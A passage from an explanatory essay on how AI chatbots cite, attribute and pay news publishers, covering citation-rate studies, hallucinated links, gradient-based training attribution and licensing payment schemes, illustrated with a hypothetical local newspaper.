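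A chatbot that retrieves pages can name its sources, but it often doesn't. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with a record of every page the chatbots found. ChatGPT cited 13% of those pages, Claude 20%, Grok 2% and DeepSeek 34%.

A low rate isn't a failing in itself, since ChatGPT found about 43 pages per question and many of them must have been useless. So the researchers also split the answers into single claims and checked each against the pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the model and the test, were supported only by a page the chatbot had found but not cited. Some of these facts probably appear on many pages, so the figure doesn't prove that the chatbot took them from the uncited page.

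The chatbots also tended to cite sites that were better known than the average site in their search results, which puts the Courier at a disadvantage. But Abu-Fadel reports that Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, thinks small outlets can appear in answers when few others have the information, especially on local topics.

Some citations are wrong. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared 98,020 claims from Overviews with the pages each Overview cited and found that 11% lacked proper support. For 7%, they found nothing about the claim in the cited pages, and for the other 4% the pages contradicted the claim or each other. Such a citation does the publisher a small wrong, because it attributes to the Courier something it never reported.

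Other links don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that models cited had probably never existed, and that 5% to 18% didn't open. When they gave three models an 83-line link-checking program, dead links fell below 1%, so companies can fix this easily. It is harder to make sure that a working page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models, found that factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations and got worse as the models searched more deeply.

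### Tracing an answer back to training data

To credit the Courier for an answer from a model's weights, someone has to work backwards from the answer. One method is to search the training data for the answer's wording, which outsiders can do for Olmo 3. The search finds copied sentences but fails when the model words the closure date differently. If fifty sites printed the same sentence, the search can't show which one the model learned it from.

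Another method estimates how much a document's training step improved the model's answer. It takes the gradient for the document and the gradient for the answer, multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

credit ≈ η · [ ∇L(document) · ∇L(answer) ]

In the miniature model, suppose the answer is "bridge" after "The council voted to close the". Both gradients are then (+0.8, −0.8) and the learning rate is 0.5, so the credit is 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.64. This is close to the actual drop in loss, which was 0.58 (from 1.61 to 1.03).

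With a real model, the developer would have to repeat this for billions of documents, using the weights as they were when the model processed each one. Every other story about councils and bridges would also get a little credit. The resulting list of tiny shares may help a researcher or an accountant, but not a resident who wants to know who reported the closure.

### Whether an unused link is enough

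Few people follow the links that retrieval provides. Pew found that users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Agarwal and Sen reported in a later article that links inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in the experiment.

Whether such a link gives the Courier the credit it deserves depends on what credit is for. A scholar's footnote serves its purpose even if nobody looks up the source, because it shows who did the work and lets a doubtful reader check. A visible and accurate link meets that standard, but an answer from a model's weights usually doesn't.

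But links from search engines also brought in readers, who paid for the reporting through adverts and subscriptions. A link that one person in a hundred follows brings in too few readers to do that. Eeman argues that frequent citation still builds recognition and gives a publisher something to bargain with, but this is true mainly for publishers large enough to get AI companies to negotiate with them.

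### What licences pay for

The terms of most AI licences are private, but some have become public. Training licences often have a fixed fee. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work under a three-year licence. The fee didn't depend on how often the resulting models drew on the book.

Newer schemes pay publishers according to how AI answers use their content. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a collective licence that divides money among publishers, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). A publisher's share depends on how much of its content an AI product retrieves, displays or uses to ground its answers, and on whether the product cites it. Using an article only to check a fact may earn the publisher less.

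Google pays about 100 publishers based on how much their content contributes to its AI answers, as The Information reports in *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The payments equal about 0.1% of the publishers' advertising revenue, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*. At that rate, a publisher with $20 million in annual advertising revenue would get $20,000, which wouldn't make up for even a small loss of readers.

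The largest publishers negotiate their own deals. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast signed a multi-year licence with Meta. Such deals can be worth up to $50 million a year, but other publishers may get as little as $0.001 a page, according to Rijo (2026) in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers*. At that rate, the Courier would need 40 million paid fetches to earn $40,000 towards a reporter's salary.

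Training is disappearing from these contracts, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), which draws on a tracker kept by Rob Kelly. There are simpler explanations for this than buyers and sellers recognising a real difference between the two uses. American judges have twice found training on books to be fair use, so developers have less reason to pay for it. A developer also needs a text only once for training, whereas an answer engine needs fresh news every week, and a publisher can cut off the supply.

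Retrieval is also easier to sell, because each fetch leaves a log entry that both sides can count. That is a real technical difference, but the count is a poor measure of what the text was worth. The Yahoo licence already distinguishes between kinds of retrieval by what the product does with the text.

Suppose 1,000 residents ask four chatbots when the bridge closes, and every chatbot gives the same correct reply. The table shows what the Courier would earn at an assumed price of $0.001, either per fetch or per answer that cites it.

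| How the chatbot gets the date | Payment per fetch | Payment per citing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the story for every question | $1 | $1 |
| Fetches it once and answers from an index | $0.001 | $1 |
| Trains on it after one fetch | $0.001 | Nothing |
| Distils it into a student model after one fetch | $0.001 | Nothing |

The reporter's work is worth the same to the residents in every row. A company that pays per fetch can save money by keeping its own copy of the story, and one that pays per citation can save money by training the story into the model's weights, so that the model can use it without linking to it.

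### Paying for the value taken

This is the main argument for basing payment on the value a company takes from a work, whatever technical method it uses. Companies could then no longer reduce what they owe by changing a system's design. Bruni makes a related argument about training, which she calls "value extraction". She argues that AI systems may draw on the value of authors' expression without supporting the incentives that produced it, even if no reader replaces a particular book with the model's output.

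The first difficulty is measuring value. Even when a retrieval system logs the pages it uses, several may support the same claim, and the company that pays also does the counting. For trained models, estimating value takes a lot of computation, and only the developer can do it. Some of the value also lies in facts, which the Courier doesn't own.

The money may also go to those who need it least. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the 100 most-cited sites received 57% of all citations in Overviews, and the most-cited was YouTube, which Google owns. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate good licences and small ones to lack the bargaining power to do so. Schrepel similarly objects that a publisher dependent on Google has little to bargain with. Agarwal and Sen add that a fee can't replace what a publisher gains from a visit, such as a new subscriber.

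Compulsory licensing would hurt small developers too. Bruni sets out the argument that it favours companies that already own large collections or can afford to buy access, and shuts out newcomers. A university laboratory couldn't buy and scan books on the scale that Anthropic did.

These objections are strongest against measuring each work's share of a trained model. They are weaker for answers based on retrieved pages, where a log exists, and payment per answer is workable there if an independent body can audit the log. For training, a collective fee set as a share of the developer's revenue would avoid most of the measurement and cost a small laboratory little, though each author's payment would only roughly reflect their contribution. A company that trains on its search logs or distils fetched pages would have to carry the record of sources over from the retrieval scheme to the training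 scheme. Otherwise, the Courier would be paid only for the first answer about the bridge.
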